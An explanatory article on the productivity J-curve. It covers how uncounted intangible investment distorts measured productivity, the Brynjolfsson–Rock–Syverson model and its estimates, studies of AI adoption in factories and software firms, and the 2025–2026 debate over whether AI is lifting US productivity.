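# The productivity J-curve and the measurement of AI's economic impact

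## How uncounted investment distorts productivity statistics

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Businesses had been installing computers for roughly two decades, yet productivity growth had slowed over that time, a mismatch that became known as Solow's paradox. The productivity J-curve is one explanation for it and for similar mismatches around other major technologies, including artificial intelligence. Besides buying new equipment, a firm has to redesign its work, retrain its staff and find out by trial what the equipment is good for. Statisticians record the cost of all this but mostly not the lasting asset it creates. Official figures therefore tend to understate productivity growth while firms are building these assets, and to overstate it later, when the assets help produce goods and services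 that statisticians do count.

Other explanations are much older. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed the common ones, including that computers made up a small share of GDP and of the capital stock. The paradox was already fading by then, since US output per hour grew 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004. Growth then slowed to 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, even though machine learning was advancing fast. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) addressed this second mismatch in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, first presented in 2017. They argued that optimism about a technology and disappointment with the statistics can both be justified, because investors judge the technology's future effects while the statistics measure past performance.

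### The terms, and the case of the electric factory

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when people work better, and also when their employer gives them more machinery. Total factor productivity (TFP) excludes the contribution of the extra machinery. It is the part of output growth that growth in measured labour and capital does not explain. Economists also call it the Solow residual because it is what remains after subtracting the contributions of those inputs. Any error in measuring output or inputs therefore affects TFP.

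A general-purpose technology is widely used, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity and computers are examples, and Brynjolfsson and his co-authors argue that AI is a strong candidate. Intangible capital means lasting productive assets without physical form, such as business processes, trained staff and software. Official statistics include some of it, such as purchased software, but omit much of it.

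The economic historian Paul David (1990) used the electrification of American factories to show how slowly the benefits of a general-purpose technology can arrive. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' account of the case, at least half of US manufacturing establishments still had no electricity in 1919, about thirty years after the shift to the kind of alternating current that became standard. Early adopters mostly wanted cheaper power to drive their machines. The larger gains came when managers replaced the plant's central power source with a separate motor for each machine. They could then arrange the machines to suit the work, which made effective assembly lines possible. This layout seems obvious in retrospect, but it took as much as thirty years to spread. Labour productivity followed a similar timetable, growing slowly for roughly a quarter of a century and then accelerating from 1915 to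 1924.

Statisticians can easily count a factory's motors. The knowledge of how to arrange the factory around them is also an asset, and people were paid to work it out, but statisticians did not include it in the capital stock. The J-curve concerns this gap in measurement, which is separate from the delay before a technology pays off. If every asset were counted, the statistics could stay accurate even if a technology took decades to pay off.

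### Why redesign counts as a cost and not as a product

Syverson's essay *Understanding AI and Productivity* (August 2026) explains the gap by comparing two teams. One puts up an office building. Its wages count as an input, and the building counts as investment, which is part of output. The other team spends the same hours reorganising the company so that it can use AI well. Its wages also count as an input, but the improved organisation isn't counted in output. Measured productivity therefore falls in the second case but not the first, even though both teams do the same amount of work at the same cost.

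Self-driving cars are an early example. The 2019 essay cites an estimate from a Brookings Institution report that investment in them exceeded $80 billion between 2014 and 2017, when consumers had bought almost nothing that resulted from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that if the whole sum had consisted of labour costs and gone into assets that statisticians do not count, it would have lowered measured US labour productivity by about 0.1% a year for three years.

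Once the reorganisation is finished, the error reverses and measured TFP growth is too high. The better organisation now helps to produce goods and services that do appear in GDP, so output rises. Because the organisation isn't counted as an input, the extra output is included in the residual.

### The model

Shinkyu Yang and Brynjolfsson combined these two effects in an unpublished 2001 paper on computer investment, and the essay on the modern paradox included a short formal version. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) give the full treatment in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a working paper they revised in January 2020 and published in a journal in 2021. The name came from Larry Summers, who saw a similarity to the J-curve in international trade, in which a country's trade balance worsens after a devaluation before it improves.

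They begin with the standard calculation. Assume competitive markets, so that each input earns what it adds to output, and constant returns to scale, so that doubling every input doubles output. Measured TFP growth is then

gA = gY − (rK/Y)·gK − (wL/Y)·gL

Here g is a growth rate, Y is measured output, K is measured capital and L is labour. The share of output that goes to the owners of capital is rK/Y, and the share that goes to workers is wL/Y. Suppose output grows 3%, capital grows 3% with a share of 35%, and labour grows 1% with a share of 65%. Capital accounts for 1.05 points of the growth and labour for 0.65, which leaves a residual of 1.3 points.

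Now add what the standard calculation omits. Total output is measured output plus the value of uncounted investment. Call the uncounted part's share of this total η (the Greek letter eta), and call the growth rate of uncounted investment gI. Growth in total output is a weighted average of the two parts, (1 − η)·gY + η·gI. On the input side there is an extra item, the accumulated stock of uncounted assets, U. Its growth rate is gU, a year's use of one unit is worth rU, and so rU·U/Y expresses what the stock earns as a fraction of measured output. Subtracting all three inputs, each weighted by its share of total output, gives true TFP growth:

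true growth = (1 − η)·gA + η·gI − (1 − η)·(rU·U/Y)·gU

The error in the official figure is measured growth minus true growth:

error = η·(gA − gI) + (1 − η)·(rU·U/Y)·gU

The part beginning with η is the missing-output term. It is negative whenever uncounted investment grows faster than measured TFP, as it will when a new technology is spreading. The rest is the missing-input term, which is positive while the uncounted stock is growing. Official statistics understate growth when the total is negative and overstate it when the total is positive.

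Because the formula uses growth rates, uncounted investment makes measured growth markedly too low only when that investment is rising. If firms spend the same sum on reorganisation every year, even a large one, output is understated by the same amount each year and measured output growth is hardly affected.

### Why the error starts negative, and when it might not

In the early investment phase, firms produce a new kind of asset at a rapidly growing rate, but the accumulated stock and its earnings are still small, so the missing-output term tends to outweigh the missing-input term. In the harvest phase, as the technology matures, spending on reorganisation grows more slowly and the stock is large, so the missing-input term becomes the larger of the two. Plotted over time, the error falls below zero and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

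Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their framework "does not mathematically imply" any general pattern, but that the economics of the situation makes this one likely. The working paper's abstract states that the missing investment "leads to" underestimation, while the abstract of the journal version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), *The Productivity J-Curve*, states only that it "can lead to" underestimation.

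The curve could take a different shape for several reasons. In the first years, the stock of uncounted assets may grow faster in percentage terms than the investment that adds to it, although the amounts are then too small to matter. Uncounted assets may also be used mainly to make more uncounted assets, in which case the missing inputs and missing outputs partly cancel. The illustrative curve also assumes that early investment proceeds smoothly. A reader who commented on Syverson's 2026 essay objected that David's factories do not fit a smooth curve, since they gained nothing from individual motors until the old power system had worn out and the owner rebuilt the plant. On that reading, both the gains and the measurement error would jump when the plant was rebuilt.

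### A worked example

The figures below are invented, but they show how the two terms trade places.

| | Investment phase | Harvest phase |
|---|---|---|
| Uncounted investment as a share of total output (η) | 2% | 4% |
| Measured TFP growth (gA) | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Growth of uncounted investment (gI) | 30% | 5% |
| Growth of the uncounted stock (gU) | 25% | 10% |
| Earnings of the stock as a share of measured output (rU·U/Y) | 1.28% | 4.17% |
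| Missing-output term, percentage points | −0.58 | −0.14 |
| Missing-input term, percentage points | +0.31 | +0.40 |
| Error in measured growth, percentage points | −0.27 | +0.26 |
| True TFP growth | 1.27% | 1.24% |

In the investment phase, the missing-output term is 0.02 × (1.0 − 30), or −0.58 points, and the missing-input term is 0.98 × 0.0128 × 25, or 0.31 points. In the harvest phase, the missing-output term is 0.04 × (1.5 − 5), or −0.14 points, and the missing-input term is 0.96 × 0.0417 × 10, or 0.40 points. Uncounted investment is still growing and still lowers the measured figure a little, but the stock of uncounted capital now has a larger effect.

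True TFP growth stayed close to 1.25% throughout, but the official series showed it rising from 1.0% to 1.5%. Someone with only that series would probably conclude that the technology had at last begun to work.

### An error in growth is not a fall in productivity

The J-curve in the model shows the error in measured TFP growth, which is the gap between measured and true growth. Measured productivity may fall when firms adopt a transformative technology, but the curve does not require it. In the example, measured TFP rises throughout. With true growth unchanged, the error would have to be nearly five times as large for measured growth to turn negative in the investment phase. Popular accounts often describe the J as the path of productivity itself. For instance, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by the economist Imas, says that measured productivity "often initially falls" when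 firms adopt such a technology.

The toy economy in the 2019 essay illustrates the same point. Measured output grows by 5% every year. Uncounted investment peaks in the fifth year and dies away by the twelfth, while the stock rises from 10 units to 1,275. With these numbers, the essay's formula gives an error that is negative in the first two years, close to zero in the third and positive from the fourth, even though measured output never contracts.

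Writing on the J-curve has not always distinguished measurement error from a slowdown in measured productivity growth. Syverson (2022) calls the curve a "(mis-)measurement phenomenon" in the workshop slides *The Productivity J-Curve*, and a VoxEU column likewise locates the J in the gap between standard and revised TFP growth. In 2026, though, Syverson also wrote that measured productivity growth "may slow or even turn negative" as a new technology begins to spread. This can happen if the error is large or true growth is low. Firms may also temporarily lose real output or efficiency while they adopt a technology, which is called an adjustment dip. Correct statistics would include that loss, so correcting for uncounted investment should not be expected to remove all of it.

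Labour productivity, the figure that most public debate relies on, has only one input, hours worked. Missing capital cannot distort that input, so the error comes entirely from output. It equals η × (gY − gI), the share of uncounted investment times the difference between measured output growth and the growth of uncounted investment. If measured output grows 2.5% in the investment phase of the example, labour productivity growth is understated by 0.55 points. In the harvest phase, with output growing 3%, it is still understated, by 0.08 points. It is overstated only if uncounted investment grows more slowly than measured output. An acceleration in output per hour during the harvest phase can therefore be real, even where the accompanying jump in TFP is partly an illusion, because workers do produce more with the help of uncounted assets.

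### What remains when growth settles down

As a technology matures, investment in it eventually stops growing faster than the capital stock it adds to. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give two different accounts of what then happens to the error in measured productivity growth. They write in their introduction that some of the effect can persist even in the long run, but in their conclusion that there is no longer any mismeasurement once accumulation reaches a steady state.

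The formula supports the introduction. If uncounted investment and its stock both grow at 3% in the harvest-phase economy, with the other figures unchanged, the missing-output term is 0.04 × (1.5 − 3), or −0.06 points, and the missing-input term is 0.96 × 0.0417 × 3, or +0.12 points. The net overstatement is 0.06 points. Any other shared growth rate would give the same result, because the stock earns about as much each year as firms spend adding to it, so the two growth effects cancel and leave η × gA, which is 4% of 1.5%. If the stock earned more than firms spent adding to it, the overstatement would be larger.

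The version of the model that the authors take to the data gives the same result. Researchers seldom observe capital's share of income directly, so they usually take it to be whatever labour does not receive. With uncounted assets about, that leftover share is wrong, and the mistake partly offsets the J-curve in both phases. Allowing for this, and assuming that the uncounted stock grows as fast as measured capital, the authors reach a simpler expression:

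true growth = (1 − η)·gA + η·(gI − gK)

Measured growth is too low only if uncounted investment outpaces measured capital by more than gA. When the two grow at the same rate, the last term disappears and true growth is (1 − η) times measured growth. The error is then zero only if there is no uncounted investment or measured TFP is not growing. The 2019 essay did reach zero error, but for an economy in which the uncounted stock had stopped growing. Syverson's 2022 slides use a more careful word for the growing economy, where mismeasurement "stabilizes".

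For most purposes a leftover of 0.06 points a year is negligible, and the conclusion's "no longer any" is a fair approximation. But the leftover doesn't fit well with another remark in the working paper, that errors in the level of productivity shrink away over the very long run. If growth were slightly overstated forever, measured productivity would first catch up with its true level, after being understated during the investment phase, and then very slowly rise above it.

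## How large the uncounted investment is, and whether adopting firms really lose output

Economists have to infer the size of the uncounted investment in the error formula because nobody records it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from the stock market. If investors pay more for a company than it would cost to replace its recorded assets, the excess may be the value of assets that its accountants left out.

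### How share prices reveal uncounted assets

"The Productivity J-Curve" uses about 268,000 yearly observations of listed US companies from 1962 to 2017. It regresses each company's market value (its shares plus its debt) on the total assets on its balance sheet and its stock of research and development (R&D) capital, accumulated from past spending. If investors valued a company with an extra $100 million of R&D capital at $200 million more than an otherwise identical company, the coefficient on R&D would be 2. This coefficient, called the intangible multiplier, is the dollars of market value per dollar of measured capital of one type. A multiplier of 2 implies one dollar of uncounted assets for each counted dollar, and a multiplier of 10 implies nine.

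Ordinary assets had a multiplier of almost exactly 1, as they should if balance sheets record them properly. The R&D multiplier was between 2.2 and 2.8. It dropped to between 1.5 and 2.0 when the estimate also included accumulated selling and administrative spending, a rough proxy for investment in organisation.

The J-curve paper had no similar company data for computers and software, so it uses a multiplier of 10, based on earlier work. In 2002, Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang had estimated that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value. The table gives the resulting corrections in the paper's January 2020 version.

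| Type of capital | Multiplier | Correction to the level of TFP | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | Estimated for each year | −1.6% | End of 2017 |
| Computer hardware | 10 (borrowed) | +3.2% | End of 2016 |
| Software | 10 (borrowed) | +12.4% | Start of 2017 |
| Combined | | +15.9% | End of 2017 |

Software accounts for most of the total. The separate corrections compound to about 14% rather than 15.9%, and the slightly different dates probably don't explain the whole difference. The hardware and software corrections alone compound to 16%.

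### Why heavy research spending produces almost no J-curve

American companies spend a lot on R&D, and the regressions suggest that this spending comes with sizeable uncounted assets. But correcting productivity for these assets changes it little, because R&D spending has been fairly steady for decades. The investment missing from output and the services missing from inputs nearly cancel, so measured productivity is only slightly overstated, as expected for a mature technology.

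Software makes up a smaller share of the economy than R&D, but investment in it has usually grown much faster than other investment. Assuming a multiplier of 10, official figures understated annual TFP growth by as much as 1.25 points at the end of the 1990s. The understatement was close to zero in 2010 and had risen to 0.30 points by the end of 2016. Hardware investment has slowed, and by the end of the data the hardware error was an overstatement of about 0.3 points.

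### The correction makes the post-2004 slowdown worse

"The Productivity J-Curve" estimates that the slowdown in US productivity growth after 2004 was larger than measured, although people often use the J-curve to argue that the slowdown was partly an illusion. Measured TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017, a drop of 1.23 percentage points. Corrected for uncounted investment, TFP growth fell from 2.20% to 0.71%, a drop of 1.49 points.

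Correcting for uncounted investment deepens the slowdown because it adds 0.57 percentage points a year to growth in the earlier period and only 0.31 to the later one. Growth was understated after 2004, but it was understated more during the software boom of the 1990s. To remove the slowdown, the later correction would have to be 1.80 points a year, almost six times the estimate. The result assumes a constant multiplier, and a higher one in recent years would increase the later correction.

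Syverson argued in 2017 that mismeasurement was an unlikely cause of the productivity slowdown, partly because productivity had slowed in dozens of countries and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how intensively they used or produced information technology. He was writing mainly about digital products whose benefits GDP misses, but his conclusion agrees with the J-curve estimates.

### A 2017 calculation for AI

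The paper also examines whether hidden AI investment could already have been lowering measured growth. GDP growth averaged 2.72% a year in 2000–2007 and 2.17% in 2010–2017. In an economy of $19.5 trillion, that difference of 0.55 percentage points is $107 billion. An outside estimate put corporate investment in AI at $26–39 billion in 2016, so firms would have needed $2.70 to $4.10 of uncounted investment for every dollar observed to account for the gap. The paper describes this as "not implausible", given the multipliers of about 12 in earlier work. It considers AI unlikely to explain much of the shortfall in the years before 2017, when firms were investing far less in it.

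The calculation understates how much uncounted investment is needed to lower measured growth by 0.55 points every year. A constant $107 billion a year would lower measured growth only in the first year, so uncounted investment would have to rise by about $107 billion each year.

### How well the assumptions hold up

The borrowed multiplier matters most, because the software correction depends on it. The 2002 estimate was 11.8 with a standard error of 4.0, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 20. "The Productivity J-Curve" also reports results for multipliers of 5, 3 and 2. Since the uncounted part is the multiplier minus one, a multiplier of 5 would reduce the software correction from 12.4% to about 5 or 6%, and a multiplier of 2 would reduce it to between 1 and 2%. Holding the multiplier constant is also questionable, because the paper's year-by-year estimates of the R&D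 multiplier varied substantially.

The method also assumes that investors price companies correctly. The authors reply that investors need only be right on average, and that share prices have the advantage of reflecting returns that will arrive late. But a surge of investor optimism would raise the multiplier even if firms had built nothing new.

Monopoly profits are harder to rule out. The model assumes perfect competition, so it cannot account for a company that is valuable because it faces few rivals. The multiplier of 1 on ordinary assets is mildly reassuring, since market power spread evenly over a company's assets would raise that figure too. Comparing each company with itself over time also removes the effect of any advantage that never changes. But neither point rules out market power that comes from the R&D itself, as it does with a patent. Investors would then be paying partly for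 protection from competitors, and the regression would count that payment as a productive asset. The costs of installing new capital also raise the multiplier, but the paper counts these as a kind of intangible asset because a rival would have to bear them too.

The simplified formula behind the estimates also assumes that the uncounted stock grows as fast as measured capital. This is least plausible for software, where the estimated J-curve is deepest. If uncounted assets accompany software in fixed proportion, and the software stock grows faster than capital in general, the uncounted stock does too. The fuller formula subtracts a term for this difference in growth rates. If the uncounted stock earned 4% of measured output and grew five points a year faster than measured capital, leaving out the term would overstate true growth by nearly 0.2 points a year, which is large relative to the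 software correction of 0.30 points.

The method could also underestimate the total, because it misses any uncounted asset that is unrelated to measured capital. Overall, the evidence that software comes with substantial uncounted investment is fairly good, but the 15.9% figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### The adjustment dip in American factories

The market-value estimates of uncounted investment don't show whether a firm really produces less while it adopts AI. The most detailed evidence on that question comes from US manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a mandatory survey of factories covering 2021. Plant managers reported whether they used AI in any of six functions, such as quality control and maintenance, and whether they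 used particular technologies, such as machine vision. The main sample has about 28,500 plants. A companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports that only 22.8% of plants used any AI.

In the raw data, plants that used more AI produced more. But among plants of similar size, age, industry, capital, management and digital equipment, a plant one standard deviation higher on the index of AI use had 1.33% lower total factor productivity (TFP). A second dataset, which followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, showed a loss of around 2% within the same firm.

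These comparisons could mislead if firms that adopt AI differ from other firms in ways the researchers can't observe. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects AI use but should affect productivity only through it. Their instrument was whether a manager had *not* named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. This method gives a far larger loss, about 44% of TFP for each standard-deviation increase in AI use.

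The 44% applies only to marginal adopters, the plants that used AI more heavily only because expertise was no obstacle. They make up about 3% of the sample. They were 60% less likely than the average plant to be highly digitalised, so they probably had poorer data for an AI system to learn from. Plants that would have adopted AI anyway, including digitally advanced ones, don't affect the estimate.

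The 44% also depends on a small difference that the method magnifies. The researchers report both steps of the calculation for labour productivity. Plants that reported no shortage of expertise were about 6% less productive, and their AI use was only 0.083 standard deviations higher. The method attributes the whole productivity gap to that small difference in AI use, so the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase is twelve times the gap. If managers who noticed a shortage of expertise also tended to run better plants, for example, the method would magnify that effect too. The researchers checked for such problems in single-plant firms and workshops making small custom orders, where expertise made no difference to AI use. In those plants, reporting a shortage had no significant relation to productivity, which supports the approach but can't prove it valid.

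The figure of 1 to 2% per standard deviation is more useful for a typical adopter. It may be somewhat low, because errors in measuring AI use bias such estimates towards zero.

### Changes between versions of the factory study

In April 2025, McElheran and colleagues gave the loss estimated with instrumental variables as "over 60 percentage points". By July, they had changed it to 44%. The underlying estimate was −0.587 on a logarithmic scale in both April and December, which converts to a 44% loss. They also dropped a claim to "causal evidence" from the July abstract, and in December they wrote that they did not aim to produce definitive causal estimates.

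The researchers also changed how much of the loss at older plants they attributed to abandoned management practices. Plants at least 25 years old had a loss of 68%, while younger plants had no significant loss. AI use also led managers at the older plants to abandon established practices, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers and making sure that everyone knew the production targets. In April the researchers attributed about a third of the older plants' loss to this, and from July about half. Only the arithmetic had changed, with the later share based on dividing the 32% loss from abandoned practices by the total loss of 68%. Because losses compound, these percentages can't simply be added, and shares should be calculated on a logarithmic scale. That gives about 35%, so the original "one third" is the better description. Either figure depends on estimates of the value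 of good management from other research, including an experiment in Indian factories.

### Why the researchers think the losses are real

Lower measured TFP can't by itself show that a factory lost output. If its engineers spend a year redesigning the production line, measured TFP falls even if the new design is worth what it cost. Profits fall too, because accountants treat the work as an expense.

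McElheran and colleagues therefore looked for physical signs of disruption. Marginal adopters accumulated more half-finished goods, which happens when one stage of production outpaces the next. They also bought more robots and cut staff. The loss of useful management practices at older plants also suggests disruption, since those practices were an intangible asset the plants already had.

This evidence shows that real disruption took place, but not how much of the measured loss it caused. The December abstract attributes the dip to costly adjustment and "not just mismeasurement", while the text makes the stronger claim that the losses do not mainly reflect mismeasurement. The abstract's weaker wording fits the evidence better. The researchers describe the early losses as partly an investment in intangible capital, and that part of the dip belongs to the measurement J-curve.

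### Whether the losses are made good

Among firms still operating in 2021, those that used more AI in 2017 had grown faster. Each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with 0.8% more employment growth, 0.5% more revenue growth and 0.3% more labour productivity growth over the four years. For young firms, the productivity figure was about 2%.

An average gain of 0.3% is small beside the earlier loss of about 2%. The two figures measure productivity somewhat differently, but they suggest that the average firm was still recovering. The gain may also be overstated, because the sample excludes firms that closed, which may include those that fared worst with AI. The researchers don't know exactly when each firm adopted AI, so they can't say how long the dip lasts or when it turns into a net gain. The surveys also predate ChatGPT, and subscribing to a chatbot for office work may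 be much less disruptive than adding machine vision to an assembly line.

### Delays and bottlenecks in recent AI use

More recent studies find that AI helps people with particular tasks but has less effect on how much their firms sell or finish. Uncounted investment and temporary drops in output while firms adjust could both contribute to this gap, but so could two simpler causes.

| Cause | What happens | Is output lost? | What ends it |
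|---|---|---|---|
| Uncounted investment (measurement J-curve) | Firms build assets that statisticians omit | No | Investment in the assets stops growing so fast |
| Adjustment dip | Adoption disrupts existing work | Yes, for a time | The firm completes the change |
| Delay | Work improves before sales do | No, but gains come late | Time |
| Bottleneck | One stage speeds up and the next cannot keep pace | No, but gains stay small | Someone redesigns or automates the slow stage |

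*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives, mostly finance chiefs, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, the executives said AI had raised their firm's labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025. They also estimated AI's effects on revenue and employment, and subtracting the employment effect from the revenue effect implies a productivity gain of only 0.6%. Both figures come from the executives' own answers, not from company accounts.

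The researchers think the likeliest explanation is delay, together with quality improvements that revenue doesn't yet reflect. They note that the implied gain executives expected for 2026 was also 1.8%, which would fit benefits reported in one year reaching sales in the next. But the executives expected to report a gain of 3.0% for 2026, so the gap between reported and implied gains would be just as wide. The executives may also be optimistic, or their firms may be passing some of the benefit on to customers through lower prices, which wouldn't show up in revenue. Some may be counting better organisation as productivity. That would be an uncounted asset, but the survey can't separate it from the rest. Delay is a reasonable explanation, but it needs to be checked against actual revenue.

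Software development offers better evidence because researchers can follow the work from one stage to the next. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tracked about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. AI agents, which can complete long tasks semi-independently, increased the amount of code written by 20 to 30%, depending on the measure. The number of finished tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The researchers found no sign that the tasks had become longer.

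The extra code was held up at review, where engineers check one another's work before it goes into use. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. Time alone does not make reviewers faster, and there is little sign that this bottleneck reflects a hidden asset whose returns will arrive later.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but releases by only 30%, in a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. Their paper, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other. In a standard production function with that elasticity and equal weights on the two, if human effort stays the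 same, doubling the AI contribution raises output by about 21%, and even an unlimited amount of AI would raise it by no more than 26%.

Demirer and his co-authors expect AI to relieve this constraint as the tools improve, for instance by taking over more of the work people now do after the code is written. Firms could also relieve it by reorganising how they review code, and the hours they spent on the reorganisation would be an uncounted investment of the kind the J-curve describes.

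## Whether AI has begun to raise measured productivity

If much of AI's benefit gets held up inside firms, it ought to be faint in national statistics. Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that it was becoming visible there all the same. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the official US productivity figures, had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, although the economy had kept growing. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

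1. US output held up in 2025, although employers added 403,000 fewer jobs than first reported.
2. Labour productivity therefore grew about 2.7%, nearly double its 1.4% average over the past decade.
3. AI explains a good part of the increase.
4. The economy is therefore leaving the investment phase of the J-curve and entering the harvest phase.

Brynjolfsson added that it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm the trend. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

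### Revisions and later quarters

Cutting 403,000 jobs from the count can add only about a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth, because the US has about 160 million payroll jobs.

Official estimates of productivity growth for 2025 were below 2.7%. The BLS first put growth for the year as a whole at 2.2% (Used Car News, *Productivity Jumped in Q4*), then at 2.1% (Used Car News, *Productivity Increased in Q4*). Brynjolfsson may have been measuring from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, which gives a higher figure, at first 2.8% and after revision 2.5%. When he wrote, forecasters expected fourth-quarter GDP to grow at an annual rate of 3.7%, but the BLS eventually put growth in business output at 1.5%.

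Three more quarters of data have since come out, and they show year-over-year productivity growth slowing. It was 2.9% in the first quarter of 2026 (Fleming, *Q1 2026*), 2.2% in the second (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026*, 2026) and 2.1% in the third (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). In the third quarter alone, productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6% (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). The year-over-year rate still fell because productivity had risen faster in the third quarter of 2025, at an annual rate of 4.9% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026), and that quarter's growth had now dropped out of the comparison.

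Productivity is still growing faster than 1.4% a year, so the later data partly meet Brynjolfsson's condition, but they don't show a turning point in 2025. Syverson, in an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, puts growth at about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5% in the 2010s. Li (2026) puts it at 2.5% since the start of 2023 in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, a San Francisco Fed economic update. By either measure, growth in 2025 was typical of a pickup that had already lasted about three years.

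The timing of the productivity pickup weakens the case for crediting AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Syverson observes that AI investment was still small relative to the economy when the pickup began. Americans had, however, started many new businesses and changed jobs more often as the pandemic eased. He doubts that AI was the sole initial cause but thinks it could be contributing by now. Economists on the Federal Reserve's staff reached a similar view in November. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge AI's effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far and attribute the pickup mostly to factors that came before generative AI. They still think large and lasting productivity effects are likely in the end.

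### Better technology, or more equipment and effort?

Utilization-adjusted TFP excludes gains from extra equipment, a more skilled workforce, and more intensive use of existing staff and machines. The table compares the San Francisco Fed's quarterly estimates of this measure with output per hour, and the last column shows the difference.

| Period | Output per hour, annual growth | Utilization-adjusted TFP, annual growth | Equipment, skills and utilization, percentage points |
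|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.3 |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| Early 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% | 1.8 |
| Year to mid-2026 | 2.04% | −0.42% | 2.46 |

The first three rows come from Li, and the last from the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), updated in August. TFP contributed only 0.2 points of the one-point pickup in labour productivity since 2023. In the year to mid-2026, harder use of staff and equipment accounted for about 1.5 points of growth, nearly three quarters of the total. Such gains can't continue for long, because firms can only work their staff and equipment so hard.

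Sceptics have emphasised the low growth in this series. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a July 2026 analysis by the economist Philip Luck for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, contrasts growth of just 0.07% over the year to the first quarter with labour productivity growth of about 2.5%. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, uses an earlier reading of 0.2%, which he describes as labour productivity although the series measures TFP. The comparison is a little unfair in both cases, because part of the gap between TFP and labour productivity growth comes from investment in new equipment, some of it for AI.

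The yearly readings are also erratic. Effort can't be observed directly, so it has to be inferred from other data, such as changes in hours per worker. Within the latest four quarters, the annual rate of adjusted TFP growth swung from 2.35% to -2.19%, but the spring decline doesn't mean that American technology got worse. The average since 2023 is a better guide, and it shows very little improvement over earlier years.

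AI could still be raising labour productivity through investment in hardware. The Decoder objects that spending on AI infrastructure may explain the GDP growth Brynjolfsson cites. That spending needn't raise output per hour at first, because building a data centre adds hours worked as well as output. But once the equipment is running, there is more capital per hour worked, which would raise labour productivity even if nobody had yet learned to use AI well.

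### Slow growth in hours

In a rival explanation of the pickup in productivity growth, Luck of CSIS argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, expecting demand to rebound, and have been reducing the surplus since. Compared with 2013–2019, output growth has barely changed, while annual growth in labour input is about 1.3 percentage points lower.

The arithmetic alone can't rule out an AI effect because, as Luck accepts, hours would also slow if AI let firms produce the same output with fewer people. He treats the slowdown in capital input growth as further evidence against an AI effect, since it is odd in a technology boom "unless intangible capital is being dramatically mismeasured". The J-curve hypothesis proposes that kind of mismeasurement, so the capital slowdown can't be used as evidence against it.

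His comparison between industries is stronger. Luck took six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, one of them built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted which industries cut back on hours after 2022 or where productivity accelerated. An industry's earlier over-retention of workers did predict its later slowdown in hours, even when he included the AI measures in the same regression.

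This evidence has two gaps. The over-retention result concerns hours, and Luck doesn't report that the same industries had the largest productivity gains. The industry figures also stop in 2024, before AI agents were widely used. Luck says the null result rules out only effects large enough to show up at the industry level by then.

Luck also contrasts the present with the 1990s, when output accelerated from the start of the boom, and with the years from 1987 to 1995, when personal computers were spreading and hours were still rising. He writes that hours are now falling. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, they grew by 0.2% over the year to mid-2026, but that is close enough to zero for his contrast to hold. Hours also depend on how many people want to work, however. Li points out that unemployment has stayed near 4% while job growth declined, which suggests that the supply of workers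 slowed along with demand. With so few extra workers to hire, even a technology boom would produce little growth in hours.

Running down a surplus of workers raises productivity only until the surplus is gone, so each further year of productivity growth above 2% makes Luck's explanation less plausible. Syverson says AI becomes a more plausible driver the longer the acceleration lasts.

### Industries that use AI most

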